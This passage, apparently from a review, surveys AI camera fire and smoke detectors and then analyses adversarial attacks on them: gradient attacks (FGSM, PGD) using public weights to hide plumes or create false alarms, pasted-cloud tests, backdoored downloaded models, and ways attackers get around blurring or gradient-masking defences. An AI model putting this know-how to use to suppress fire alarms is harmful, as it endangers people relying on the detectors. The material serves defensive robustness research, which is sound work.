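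Puech and colleagues treat 2024 as the fairest year because the network's planners relied partly on earlier fire records to choose camera sites, but the earlier years look much the same. The dataset has 817 ignitions for 2024, fewer than the 915 fires that the cameras reportedly found first in 2025. The two figures probably cover different kinds of fire, so dividing one by the other would not give a detection rate.

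The comparison is part of an argument for drones. In a simulation, a drone network costing $100 million over five years found 97.2% of the 2024 fires. The simulation has the same weakness as the camera estimate, because a fire counts as found once a drone comes close enough. With a 10 km range, the existing cameras cover more ignitions than a $20 million drone network would (27.2%) but fewer than a $50 million one (57.9%).

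### Pano AI

Pano AI is a San Francisco company that sells wildfire detection to electricity companies and other customers. According to IEEE Climate Magazine's *Panoramic AI Cameras Spot Wildfires in Remote Areas* (2026), it monitors more than 70 million acres (about 283,000 km²) in 18 US states, and also has cameras in Australia and Canada. The article does not give the total number of cameras. At the stated range of ten miles, one station covers about 814 km², so covering the monitored US area would take about 350 stations with two cameras each. The real number could be lower if Pano counts land beyond the stated range, or higher if the stations' coverage areas overlap.

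Bandar El-Eita, Pano's marketing chief, says the company has one AI model for daylight and another for night. Pano trained its AI on more than 4 billion images from its own cameras. The daylight model searches for smoke that rises higher than 100 feet (30 metres), and at night the system uses near-infrared pictures and commercial satellite data. El-Eita does not name an architecture, and the description fits a CNN, a transformer or a combination of the two.

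Each station photographs its surroundings once a minute. If the AI flags smoke, a person can point one of the two cameras at it while the other keeps scanning. The cameras are in slightly different positions, which also helps to locate the smoke.

The utility Portland General Electric has installed 39 of these cameras in Oregon since 2021. In 2024 one of them detected a brush fire near Cherry Grove, where mobile coverage is poor. John Farmer, the utility's spokesperson, says the camera system alerted the utility and the emergency agencies half an hour before the first 911 call. Waiting for smoke in three consecutive images would have shortened that lead by only two minutes. This is a customer's account of one success, and it doesn't show how often the cameras miss a fire or report one late.

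False alarms can come from sources that no public dataset is likely to cover. In Aspen, Colorado, Pano's system once mistook snow blowers preparing ski slopes in November for a series of fires. Pano now lets customers mark exclusion areas around known sources of false alarms, such as factory chimneys, but the system may also ignore real smoke in those areas.

### ALERTWest

ALERTWest, a DigitalPath subsidiary, offers similar technology to other western states. Moye (2026) reports in *Using AI to Detect Wildfires Faster* that several agencies in Oregon use AI with a "human in the loop", a person who checks what the software finds. The ALERTWest website also shows live pictures from other organisations' cameras, including one at Powell Butte in central Oregon.

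Because DigitalPath built the 2023 CNN for California, ALERTWest may use a related model, but neither Moye nor Caulfield says so or gives a separate camera total or error rate for ALERTWest. Even if the model were the same, results from California would not establish ALERTWest's error rate, because the terrain, the weather and the people checking the alerts are different.

### CICLOPE

Portugal's CICLOPE system is a large network of camera towers that operates without a CNN. In *Wildfire Detection With Deep Learning*, Gonçalves, Brandão and Ferreira (2024) report that it monitors more than 2.7 million hectares, about 30% of mainland Portugal, but they do not give the number of towers. The towers carry ordinary and infrared cameras that rotate 360 degrees and can detect smoke about 20 km away.

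The detector in use follows a hand-written rule that compares frames and marks areas that suddenly become brighter or darker. Operators in control centres then see and hear an alert and decide whether it is real. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, the rule finds most fires but produces so many false alarms that operators lose confidence in it and can miss real fires.

The team proposed a CNN as a second check. It takes only the area the rule has marked, plus a margin, and analyses it in two channels. One is DenseNet, a standard CNN in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The other is a smaller network for picking out fine detail, with attention modules that give more weight to useful positions and feature maps. The team trained the two separately, and a final stage combines their features into one decision.

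#### What 99.7% accuracy means

The team had 5,042 images with real smoke and 3,949 false alarms from CICLOPE's cameras. Clouds and fog caused 82% of the false alarms, and most of the others came from shadows and changing light on fields and forest. The team set aside 10% of each set for testing, apparently at random, or about 504 smoke images and 395 false alarms.

The two-channel network reached an accuracy of 99.7% and a false alarm rate of 0.20%. On a test of this size, these figures are consistent with three errors, with one false alarm accepted as a fire and two fires rejected. DenseNet alone reached 99.3% accuracy, or about six errors. Adding the second channel meant about three fewer errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

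Gonçalves and colleagues define the false alarm rate differently from most of the studies described so far. They divide the false alarms that the network accepted by all the alarms it accepted, which gives about 1 in 500. Dividing by the number of images without smoke gives 1 in 395, or 0.25%. The difference is small here because more than half of the test images contain smoke, but it can be large in operation. Suppose the rule raised 1,000 alarms in a day and 30 were real. A network that accepted 0.25% of the false ones would pass about two and a half of them to the operators along with the 30 fires. By the team's definition, the false alarm rate would rise from 0.2% to about 8%, even though the network's error rate had not changed.

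There are also reasons to doubt that the network would do as well on new alarms:

- The false alarms came from image sets labelled Leiria, while the real ones came from a Castelo Branco set and a collection of fires from 2020. The network could have learned differences between the places.
- False alarms were most common between 8 and 10 in the morning, and real ones between 11 and 5. The colour and angle of the light could therefore have given away part of the answer.
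- The images came from only 195 days, an average of 46 a day. Gonçalves and colleagues do not describe keeping all images of one fire or cloud bank together, so some test images may closely resemble training images.

The way the team cropped the images may matter even more. CICLOPE's rule drew the boxes around all the false alarms, but people drew 89% of the boxes around the real ones. The automatic boxes averaged 1,930 pixels in area, and the hand-drawn ones 43,095. To make the crops more alike, the team added 150 pixels on each side of the automatic boxes and 5 on each side of the others. If the average boxes were square, the crops would be about 344 pixels wide for the automatic boxes and 218 for the hand-drawn ones. The software resized both to 224 by 224, which shrinks the first by a third and hardly changes the second. A network could partly separate fires from false alarms by how sharp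 the image is, or by how much of the crop the marked object fills.

This might also help explain why the networks were more accurate on crops than on whole images. Gonçalves and colleagues attribute the difference to removing distracting background. A fairer test would use automatic boxes for every image and reserve a few towers and a whole fire season for testing.

With a second check, an alarm reaches an operator only if both stages accept it. A suppression attack therefore has to defeat only one stage, while a triggering attack has to fool both stages and then the operator. Adding the CNN would make false alarms harder to cause but might make real fires slightly easier to hide. Gonçalves and colleagues propose the network for CICLOPE but do not report that operators are using it.

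### Products for buildings and industry

Video fire detection in warehouses and tunnels is usually a commercial product. Bosch's AVIOTEC is a camera with built-in flame and smoke detection. Fike's SigniFire also detects flame and smoke in video, and the Belgian company Araani makes detection software that runs on network cameras. These products existed in some form before CNNs became common in fire detection, so a particular version may not use one, even if it is described as "AI-based".

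Dumitru and Spînu looked at Verkada, Avigilon and BriefCam, which search video for people and vehicles. They found that such commercial surveillance systems tend to be expensive, depend on particular hardware and give customers little insight into how the software produces its results. The last criticism also applies to any fire detector whose maker withholds the model. A customer may be able to adjust the detector's sensitivity and delay, as with those that BRE tested, but still be unable to examine what it responds to.

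#### Standards and approvals

NFPA 72, the US fire alarm code, covers the design and installation of fire detection, including video detection. UL 268B covers video smoke detectors, and FM 3260 covers detectors that sense radiation from flames. ISO/TS 7240-29 is an international technical specification for video fire detectors. A product can meet a requirement for flame without having passed a test for smoke, so it matters which kind of detection an approval covers.

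An approval shows that a product passed particular tests, such as reacting correctly to a test fire. It is evidence that the product resists spoofed input only if those tests included deliberate deception. After a software update, a retrained model may also respond differently from the version tested in the laboratory.

BRE's experiments with recorded flames and smoke show how hard it is to design a test that is both repeatable and secure. A detector that correctly recognised the screen as a fake would fail a test that uses recordings. If laboratories replaced real fires with recordings, they could reward detectors that are easy to fool, unless they also tested whether a detector rejects recordings in other settings.

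BRE's hangar fires provide independent evidence of performance, but Chagger didn't name the products, so a buyer can't match the results to AVIOTEC, SigniFire or any other product. To find out how a detector performs on faint smoke in a particular building, someone would have to test it there.

### Open-source systems

Open-source detectors range from research code, such as FireNet's, to Pyronear's working wildfire systems. YOLO models trained on D-Fire are also public. Anyone can run these models on a camera's video, but they must also choose the threshold, set up temporal confirmation and decide who receives an alarm.

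The errors of public models are often better documented than those of commercial systems. Sandireddy measured the miss rates of two public D-Fire models without needing the developers' permission, and other researchers can check his results. The wildfire camera networks have been used on far more real fires, but outsiders can't repeat a count such as CAL FIRE's 3,600.

Some people add fire detection to general surveillance software. Frigate is a popular open-source video recorder that recognises objects on the user's own hardware. Dumitru and Spînu note that its default models were trained on general collections such as COCO, a large set of pictures of everyday objects, so specialised tasks require an added model. Two Frigate users may therefore have completely different fire models, so no single miss rate applies to fire detection in Frigate.

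ZoneMinder, an older program, connects to AI models through external scripts. These often run only after a simpler program detects motion, which reduces computation but adds delay. In that setup, if the motion detector misses thin, slow smoke, the fire model never receives the frames.

Dumitru and Spînu have published the full source code of their system, which includes the YOLOv10 fire and smoke detector and the five filters that reduced false alarms on FIRESENSE. The detector runs alongside face recognition, number plate reading, weapon detection and action recognition on one graphics processor, with a delay of less than 100 milliseconds per frame. Operators can switch each detector on or off while the system is running. To limit repeated alarms, the software waits for a set time before raising another alarm of the same type for the same camera and subject. If this wait is too long, a real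 fire that starts soon after a false alarm may not produce a new one.

Dumitru and Spînu also tested the complete system for speed and stability, but they do not report months of use at a site with real fires. This gap is common in open-source work, where the code and test scores are available but nobody knows how many cameras run a given model or how often it fails in use.

### What public weights give an attacker

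A trained network consists of an architecture and its weights. If both are public, an attacker who knows that a site uses the model can run an identical copy on another computer. This gives the attacker white-box access without breaking into any system.

The copy shows the exact score for any picture, so the attacker can see immediately whether a change has lowered a smoke image's score below the alarm threshold. The real system's only visible response might be an alarm, and failed attempts could alert the staff.

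The copy also makes it possible to calculate the gradient. With the weights, one forward and one backward pass through the network give the effect of each of the 1.2 million values in a 640 by 640 colour image. Without them, the most basic method is to change one value at a time and rerun the detector. At the 12.8 milliseconds per image that Joshi and colleagues measured for YOLOv8n, this would take more than four hours for a single image. On an installed camera that checks one image a minute, it would take more than two years. Better black-box methods need far fewer attempts, but white-box access still saves a great deal of work.

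If the code for the alarm is also public, the attacker may know the default threshold, the minimum box size and the number of frames required for confirmation. The attacker can then use the whole procedure to test an attack that lowers the score only some of the time.

An attack developed on public weights may not work at a particular site. The site may run another model, or may have changed the weights by training the public model further on its own images. Its threshold may differ from the default. An attacker who can only change the scene also has to deal with the effects of distance, weather, the camera and compression, which can't be learned from the downloaded files.

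Keeping a detector's weights secret prevents the easiest attacks but leaves others. An attacker can still develop false inputs on a similar public model, or buy a commercial detector and test images on it in private. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest users to defend their systems. The owner of an open system can run the same attacks before anyone else does, train the model on the failures and measure whether that helped, while the owner of a closed product depends on the maker to have done this.

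## Altered pixels and robust training

An attacker who can edit a picture before it reaches the CNN can use the network's gradient to find small changes that raise or lower its fire score. Such attacks work well on many other kinds of image, but researchers have rarely tried them on images of fire. One published attack targeted a classifier with a fire class. Training that classifier on attacked pictures made it far harder to fool, but it then missed more fires in unaltered pictures. Apparently no one has published an attack on an object detector for smoke or flame. Most of the evidence on altered pictures of wildfire smoke comes from WARP, a test that uses random noise and pasted clouds, which are much weaker than gradient-based attacks.

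### Finding the pixels to change

Where training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, an attack adjusts the picture to increase it. If *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label and *r* the change, the attacker tries to

maximise Loss(*x* + *r*, *y*), while changing no pixel value by more than ε.

The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. With ε = 2/255, each red, green or blue value can rise or fall by up to two levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

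The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, takes a single step:

altered picture = picture + ε × sign(gradient).

The gradient shows how fast the loss would grow if each pixel value rose. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every value moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

A toy fire detector shows why tiny changes can add up. Suppose it multiplies each of the 1,228,800 values in a 640 by 640 colour picture by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.001, ignoring their signs. A picture of a fire has a sum of 2.94, which gives a score of 0.95. FGSM lowers every value that has a positive weight by 2/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount.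 All the changes then push the sum down, by a total of

1,228,800 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 9.6.

The new sum is about −6.7, and the new score is about 0.001. Even changing each value by one brightness level would reduce the score to 0.13, below any threshold in common use. The same attack with the signs reversed would raise the score of a clear picture from 0.05 to 0.999.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size and the signs of the changes are random, a change of 2/255 typically shifts the sum by only

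0.001 × √1,228,800 × 2/255 ≈ 0.009,

and the score stays at 0.95. The calculated change moves the sum about 1,100 times as far.

Real networks aren't linear, so the gradient changes as the picture changes, and one large step may overshoot. Iterated attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. The basic iterative method starts from the original picture, and projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a slightly randomised copy. If a step takes a pixel value past the limit on how much it may change, PGD moves it back to the limit. With a limit of 8 levels and steps of 2, five steps in the same direction would take a pixel from 120 to 130, so PGD sets it to 128.

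In *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), Podder and Ghosh tested attacks on a simple network that classified handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. The single-step FGSM reduced the network's accuracy to 10%, and the basic iterative method reduced it to 2% with almost the same overall distortion. PGD reduced it to 1.35%, but it also distorted the pictures much more, so that result is not a fair comparison. The percentages do not carry over to smoke and flame, but the advantage of several steps over one should, because it comes from the mathematics of the attacks.

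### Making boxes vanish or appear

An attack on an object detector needs a different objective from an attack on a classifier. The training loss of a YOLO detector includes the position of the box, and an attacker could raise that part of the loss by shifting the box around a plume a little to one side. The alarm would still sound. For a suppression attack, the useful objective is to lower the smoke and fire scores of all the boxes:

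minimise the highest score of any fire or smoke box.

*Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) says that detectors are much harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker must suppress many boxes at once. An attacker who wants to trigger a false alarm can instead pick one position in the background and raise its smoke score until a box appears.

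In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) attacked a YOLOv3 vehicle detector to suppress its detections, targeting the score that indicates whether a box contains any object. They warn that such attacks can be sensitive to the object's type, orientation, position and scale. This weakness probably matters more for fire than for vehicles. A plume grows and changes shape, so an alteration that hides it at ten pixels across may fail a few minutes later when it is forty pixels across. But a fixed camera always records the same background, which makes the attack easier. An attack on YOLO11, which has no separate object score, would have to lower the class scores directly.

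An attack can misplace a detector's boxes instead of removing them. In an example in *Fluently Lying* (2026), a PGD attack with a limit of 8/255 removed all five correct boxes that YOLOv3-tiny had drawn around everyday objects. The same attack on EMS-YOLO, a detector whose units communicate in brief pulses, left five boxes, none of them on an object. Monitoring only the number of boxes would not have revealed the EMS-YOLO failure. If a fire detector failed this way, the alarm would still sound, but it might send a crew to the wrong hillside. If all the boxes disappeared, the failure would be harder to notice than in traffic video, because a fire camera normally shows no fire and its detector draws no boxes.

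Live video also limits how much an attacker can calculate. Joshi and colleagues measured 12.8 milliseconds per picture for YOLOv8n. If calculating a gradient adds about twice that time, a ten-step attack would take roughly 0.4 seconds per frame, which is fast enough for a camera that supplies one picture a minute but too slow for 25 frames per second. An attacker could work faster by training a second network to produce the change in one pass, as *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* did for faces. All these attacks require control of the frames on their way to the model, and someone with that much access could simply replace them.

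### A gradient attack on pictures of fire

*Adversarial Training for Aerial Disaster Recognition* reports the closest published experiment to an attack on a fire detector. Kose and Zhou (2025) trained ResNet-50, a standard CNN classifier, on 3,200 aerial pictures of fires, floods, collapsed buildings and normal scenes. It correctly labelled 93.25% of another 400 pictures, 100 from each class. They then attacked these test pictures using PGD with limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, five step sizes, and 10, 20 or 30 steps.

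The attack reduced accuracy to between 21.00% and 31.25%, about as accurate as guessing randomly among four equally common classes (25%). Even the smallest step size, 0.001, which can change a pixel value by at most 0.01 (about 2.6 brightness levels) over ten steps, reduced accuracy to 31.00%. That result was the same for all three limits because the attack never reached any of them.

These figures do not give a miss rate for fire, because Kose and Zhou report results for each class on unaltered pictures but only overall accuracy under attack. They also counted any wrong label as a successful attack. A fire labelled as a flood would be an error in the study, but a system that alerted staff to every kind of disaster would still raise an alarm. To suppress that alarm, an attacker would have to change the label to "normal", and nobody has reported how often that happened.

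The attack may also have missed some weaknesses. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that iterated attacks left several undefended classifiers of aerial scenes with almost no correct answers. The network that Kose and Zhou attacked still labelled at least 21% of the pictures correctly, even when PGD could change each value by 16 levels. A stronger attack would probably have reduced that share further.

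The network also labelled whole pictures taken from above, many of them with visible flames or heavy smoke, while a detector using a hillside camera has to find a small plume seen from the side. The result shows that a CNN's response to fire can be fragile when an attacker has its weights, but it is little help in estimating how many brightness levels someone would need to change to hide a plume from YOLOv8n.

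### How WARP tests wildfire detectors

Ide and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models*, tested two object detectors on altered pictures of wildfire smoke. Their method, the Wildfire Adversarial Robustness Procedure (WARP), doesn't need a detector's weights or gradients, so it works the same way on a CNN and a transformer. Ide and Yang trained YOLOv8n and RT-DETR-l on 2,704 pictures from the *Nemo* collection and tested them on 1,661 pictures, all containing smoke, that Govil and colleagues had collected from hillside cameras.

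YOLOv8n drew at least one box in 1,496 of the unaltered pictures and RT-DETR-l in 1,102, which gives miss rates of about 10% and 34%. WARP counts a picture as detected if it has a box anywhere, so these counts include any pictures whose only box was on a cloud or a ridge.

#### Random noise over the whole picture

WARP first adds noise to every pixel:

altered picture = (1 − *a*) × picture + *a* × σ × *r*.

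Here *a* is the noise level, σ is the standard deviation of the picture's pixel values, and *r* is a random number drawn separately for each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A picture with stronger contrasts therefore receives stronger noise. Ide and Yang raised *a* from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.001 and measured how much of its original mAP each detector lost.

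| Noise level | YOLOv8n, mAP lost | RT-DETR-l, mAP lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 50.8% | 86.5% |
| 0.40 | 89.5% | 99.2% |

The gap between the detectors was widest at 0.21. In one example at that level, YOLOv8n's score for a plume fell from 0.79 to 0.62, and RT-DETR-l's fell from 0.82 to 0.38. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, only YOLOv8n would have raised the alarm, but with 0.25 both would have. YOLOv8n also tended to detect only smoke that had become clearly white, while RT-DETR-l began to draw boxes on empty sky.

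The formula adds noise, but its factor (1 − *a*) also darkens the picture and reduces its contrast. Suppose σ is 50 brightness levels, and thin smoke has raised dark trees from 80 to 92. At a noise level of 0.21, the trees fall to 63 and the smoke to 73, so the difference shrinks from 12 levels to 9.5. The noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 10.5 levels, slightly more than the contrast of the smoke. But averaging over a plume of 27 pixels reduces the noise to about 2 levels, so the smoke is still measurable. Ide and Yang do not report a test with the darkening but no noise, which would show how much each change contributed.

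mAP falls when a detector misses fires, draws looser boxes or adds false ones, so a 50.8% drop in mAP does not mean that YOLOv8n missed half the fires.

Ide and Yang think the transformer may be more sensitive because there was little training data. They cite studies on larger, general datasets in which transformers resisted noise better than CNNs. Their experiment compares one small CNN with one much larger transformer, so it can't show that CNNs are generally the safer choice for detecting smoke.

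#### One small cloud in 625 places

The other part of WARP pastes a picture of a white cloud, 25 by 25 pixels, into each test picture. Ide and Yang divided every picture into a grid of 25 by 25 cells, placed the cloud in the centre of one cell, ran the detector, and repeated this for all 625 cells. With 1,661 pictures, that makes 1,038,125 placements for each detector. Three measures describe the results:

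- α is the share of placements that turn detected smoke into missed smoke.
- β is the share that turn missed smoke into detected smoke.
- γ is the share in which a predicted box fits the cloud with an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Measure | YOLOv8n | RT-DETR-l |
|---|---|---|
| α, detected smoke becomes missed | 0.00000867 | 0 |
| β, missed smoke becomes detected | 0.495 | 0.337 |
| γ, a box lands on the cloud | 0.0000308 | 0.0000944 |

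Ide and Yang appear to reverse the meaning of β in their text. They write that one cloud easily flips a smoke-positive prediction, with a probability of about 50% for the CNN and 34% for the transformer. By their equations, those figures are the probability that a detector finds smoke after the cloud appears, given that it missed the smoke before. The cloud almost never made a detector lose smoke it had already found. This happened in nine of 1,038,125 placements for YOLOv8n (α = 0.00000867) and in none for RT-DETR-l.

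The reported values of β are doubtful even when β is interpreted correctly. Ide and Yang say they averaged each measure over all 1,661 pictures. Only pictures that the detector originally missed can contribute to β, and YOLOv8n missed 165, so its average can't exceed 165 / 1,661 = 0.099. The reported value is five times that. For RT-DETR-l, the maximum is 559 / 1,661 = 0.337, which is exactly the reported value. That would mean that a small cloud anywhere in the picture made the transformer detect smoke in every picture it had missed.

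That is hard to believe, because γ shows that boxes hardly ever landed on the cloud itself. The pictures with clouds may have gone through a different score threshold or resizing step from the originals. Running the unaltered pictures through the same steps would show whether this explains the result. Until someone does so, neither value of β is good evidence about clouds.

In the counts behind γ, YOLOv8n drew a box on the cloud in 32 placements (about one in 32,000) and RT-DETR-l in 98 (about one in 11,000). These shares understate what an attacker could do, because an attacker would not choose the position at random. By choosing the best of the 625 positions in each picture, an attacker could have made YOLOv8n draw a box on the cloud in 32 pictures (1.9%) and RT-DETR-l in 91 (5.5%). The best position would have hidden smoke from YOLOv8n in at most nine (0.6%) of the 1,496 pictures in which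 it had found smoke.

Most of these errors occurred close to real smoke. A horizontal strip covering the middle fifth of the picture contained 81% of YOLOv8n's errors and 88% of RT-DETR-l's, along with most of the labelled smoke. Ide and Yang suggest that the detectors may have mistaken the cloud for the base of the plume, or learned to expect smoke in that part of the picture. Either way, an alarm would often have been correct, because there was a real fire nearby.

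All the pictures in WARP's test set contain smoke, so WARP doesn't measure how easily a cloud can trigger a false alarm on a clear day. It also doesn't measure the strongest attack, because its cloud has a fixed shape and its noise is random. In satellite imaging, *Defense Against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object* (2024) deals with clouds that an attacker has designed to mislead the model. Such a cloud might fool a smoke detector far more often than WARP's does, but nobody appears to have tested this.

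### Backdoors in downloaded models

An attacker who trains a model can build in a backdoor by giving some of the training pictures a trigger, such as a particular sticker, and a false label. The finished model works normally until it receives a picture with the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) considers an attacker who trains a mushroom detector and delivers it to customers, and anyone who downloads a fire detector from an unknown developer runs a similar risk. Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, built temperature-based triggers into thermal infrared detectors, and report success rates of up to 98.21% on digital images and 98.38% in tests with a real camera at an intersection and a car park. No comparable test of a smoke or flame model seems to exist, but a fire detector learns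 from labelled pictures in the same way and has no special protection. One defence is to continue training on pictures from a trusted source. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that even small amounts of clean data greatly weakened backdoors, without any knowledge of how the attacker had made them. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), named after its method and not about flames, instead corrects the model while it is running. Another program must first flag suspicious pictures, but the method still worked when 20% of the flagged pictures were harmless, with a loss of about four percentage points in accuracy on pictures with the trigger.

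### More varied training pictures

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of training pictures so that the network learns to give the right answer despite the changes. Ide and Yang propose four kinds for wildfire detectors:

- **Noise:** add random noise at levels from about 0.1 to 0.4.
- **Clouds:** paste small clouds into the middle strip, where most of the errors occurred, and into the sky.
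- **Collages:** combine pictures with and without smoke into one.
- **Crops:** cut each picture into four quarters and enlarge each quarter to the normal input size.

In their abstract, Ide and Yang present these methods as improving precision and robustness, but they did not retrain either detector with them and leave the analysis to future studies. Kose and Zhou nevertheless write that the methods improved accuracy, so a reader relying on that summary would think someone had already tested the defence.

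Each method has a plausible benefit and a drawback for small plumes. At a noise level of 0.4, the 12-level contrast in the earlier example shrinks to about 7 levels, while the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 20. The picture is still labelled "smoke", so the network may learn to report smoke where hardly any is visible. Collages helped the *Nemo* team reduce false alarms, but a two-by-two collage halves the width of a plume that may already be only five pixels across. Cropping a picture into quarters doubles the plume's width and produces some crops without smoke, which would be useful because about 90% of the *Nemo* pictures contain smoke. The benefit may be smaller if the installed system shrinks whole frames, because the plumes it receives will be half as wide as those in the crops.

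Augmentation mainly protects against changes that resemble the added ones. Training with noise should help with a poor camera signal, and training with pasted clouds may help on cloudy days, but neither prepares a network well for a calculated attack. Even noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels shifts the sum in the toy detector by only about 0.09. This hardly affects the loss, so training with noise does little to correct the weakness that lets FGSM shift the sum by 9.6.

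### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training adds calculated attacks to the training itself. For each picture, the software first finds the allowed change that does the most damage, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture:

minimise over the weights: the average of [the maximum over *r* of Loss(*x* + *r*, *y*)].

The attack is the solution to the inner maximization, which PGD can only approximate. As the weights change, old attacks become less effective, so the software has to calculate new ones throughout training.

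Kose and Zhou retrained ResNet-50 this way with equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. The fire error counts in the last two rows below are a separate calculation from the precision and recall they report.

| Result | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 93.25% | 91.00% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 21.00–31.25% | 75.0–87.2% |
| Unaltered fire pictures missed | 2 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
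| Other unaltered pictures labelled as fire | about 19 of 300 | about 10 of 300 |

Adversarial training lowered overall accuracy by 2.25 percentage points, or nine pictures out of 400. The change in the fire class matters more for an alarm. The number of false fire labels fell by roughly half, but the miss rate rose from 2% to 8%. A higher alarm threshold would have a similar effect, so part of the rise in misses may reflect a shift between the two kinds of error rather than a loss of ability. It may also be partly due to chance, since the test has only 100 fire pictures and the difference is six.

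The accuracy figures under attack call for some caution. Accuracy on 400 pictures can only change in steps of 0.25 percentage points, but several of the reported values, such as 85.1%, are not multiples of 0.25. They may be averages over several trained networks, though Kose and Zhou do not say so. The improvement over ordinary training is too large to be explained by rounding or averaging.

Adversarial training also takes much longer. A ten-step attack adds ten passes through the network for each attacked picture. If half the pictures are attacked, training takes about six times as much computing as usual with ten steps, and about 16 times as much with 30. Once installed for use with a camera, the trained network runs at its normal speed.

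Robust training has a more basic problem with faint smoke. In the earlier example, thin smoke added 12 levels to the dark trees. An attacker who can change every pixel value by up to 16 levels could subtract those 12 and restore the picture of the trees exactly, leaving no smoke for any network to find. The attacker could also add 12 levels to a clear hillside to create a plume that looks just like a real one. Training with a limit of 16/255 would therefore give the network nearly identical pictures with opposite labels. With a limit of 4/255, at least 8 of the 12 levels would remain, so the network would still have some smoke to learn from.

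The limits used in general image research, often 8/255, may therefore not suit smoke detectors. A bright flame against a dark wall may differ from its background by more than 100 levels, which leaves much more room for robust training. Kose and Zhou do not separate flames from smoke, or strong smoke from faint smoke, so we can't tell from their overall accuracy where the limit begins to matter.

Detectors that use infrared cameras may need separate training. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues adapt adversarial training to infrared object detectors by adding knowledge of how objects give off heat (*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*). The method comes from general object detection, so it would need to be tested on an infrared fire detector.

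### Filtering the picture

A filter is meant to remove the attack before the picture reaches the network. Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, which weakens a change that varies from one pixel to the next. JPEG compression has a similar effect because it discards fine detail. Neither requires retraining the network, so both are easy to add to an existing system.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested filtering as a defense for software that distinguishes AI-generated images from real ones. Light JPEG compression (quality 90) or a little blur slightly improved results under attack. Stronger compression or blur did more harm than good, and the filtered fakes generally still went undetected. Fine detail is especially important in that task, so these results don't show the best filter strength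 for fire detection. But detecting faint smoke also depends on small differences in brightness, and a filter can't separate those from an attacker's changes.

Replacing each pixel with the average of the surrounding 5 by 5 pixels weakens a thin wisp of smoke about as much as shrinking the picture does. A wisp two pixels wide and 12 levels brighter than the trees behind it ends up at most 4.8 levels brighter. A median filter, which uses the middle value of the 25 pixels, removes it completely because the wisp covers only ten of them. A large flame would lose little more than its sharp edges.

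Early smoke is the hardest case even without a filter. The fires that Sandireddy's detectors missed included a faint plume in haze and a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset. A filter that made the system more robust on average could still increase the miss rate for these pictures, so a useful test would report results for smoke-only pictures separately.

Another kind of filter rebuilds the picture with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise step by step. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* applied this method to aerial scenes and reports the best accuracy of the defences compared for most networks and attacks. Airports and farmland have large, regular structures that a model can restore, but a small patch of smoke looks more like the noise the model has learned to remove. The rebuilt image might show a natural-looking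 hillside with no smoke.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can appear strong because the attack used to test it was not designed to get past it. For example, if a system blurs each picture, testers may calculate an attack on the network alone and find that the blur removes most of it. An attacker who knows about the blur would calculate the gradient through the filter and the network together, which would produce a smoother change. A blur over 5 by 5 pixels weakens a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, but if a 20 by 20 pixel area is made uniformly two levels darker, the blur does not reduce the darkening in the middle of that area.

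Some filters, such as rounding, have no useful gradient because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output. This stops a simple gradient attack, but an attacker can get around it by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the filter is randomized, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

The toy detector shows how a network can seem robust without becoming any safer. Multiplying its weights, and any constant it adds, by 100 raises the sum for the fire picture from 2.94 to 294. The score is then so close to 1 that an ordinary computer rounds it to 1, so the calculated gradient of the loss is zero and FGSM changes nothing. But an attack calculated on the original detector still works on the new one, because a change of 2/255 shifts the new sum by 964, to about −670, and the score drops to zero. An attacker who knows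 why the gradient is zero can also use the gradient of the sum instead of the loss.

A few checks can reveal this kind of false security. An attack with several steps should lower accuracy at least as much as an attack with one, and a calculated attack should lower it more than random noise of the same size. Accuracy should also approach zero as the limit on pixel changes grows, since an attacker with no limit can replace the whole picture. Kose and Zhou's ordinary network was still at least 21% accurate at their largest limit, which is one reason to suspect that stronger attacks exist.

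The measured benefit of adversarial training also depends on whether the researchers calculated the test attacks on the retrained network, since attacks calculated on the old network may fail simply because the weights have changed. Kose and Zhou used the same attack settings before and after training but do not state whether they recalculated the altered pictures for each new network. They name black-box attacks and attacks transferred from other models as future work.

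Testing fire alarms against an informed attacker is realistic, because anyone can download an open-source detector with its filter and default threshold. The attack should target the alarm, not just the network. For YOLOv8n with a three-frame rule, that would mean altering whole video sequences of fires, including faint ones, and counting how many never raise an alarm. Testing whether an attacker can trigger false alarms would require a separate test on scenes without fire or smoke, using the same threshold and rule.

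## Attacks in front of the camera

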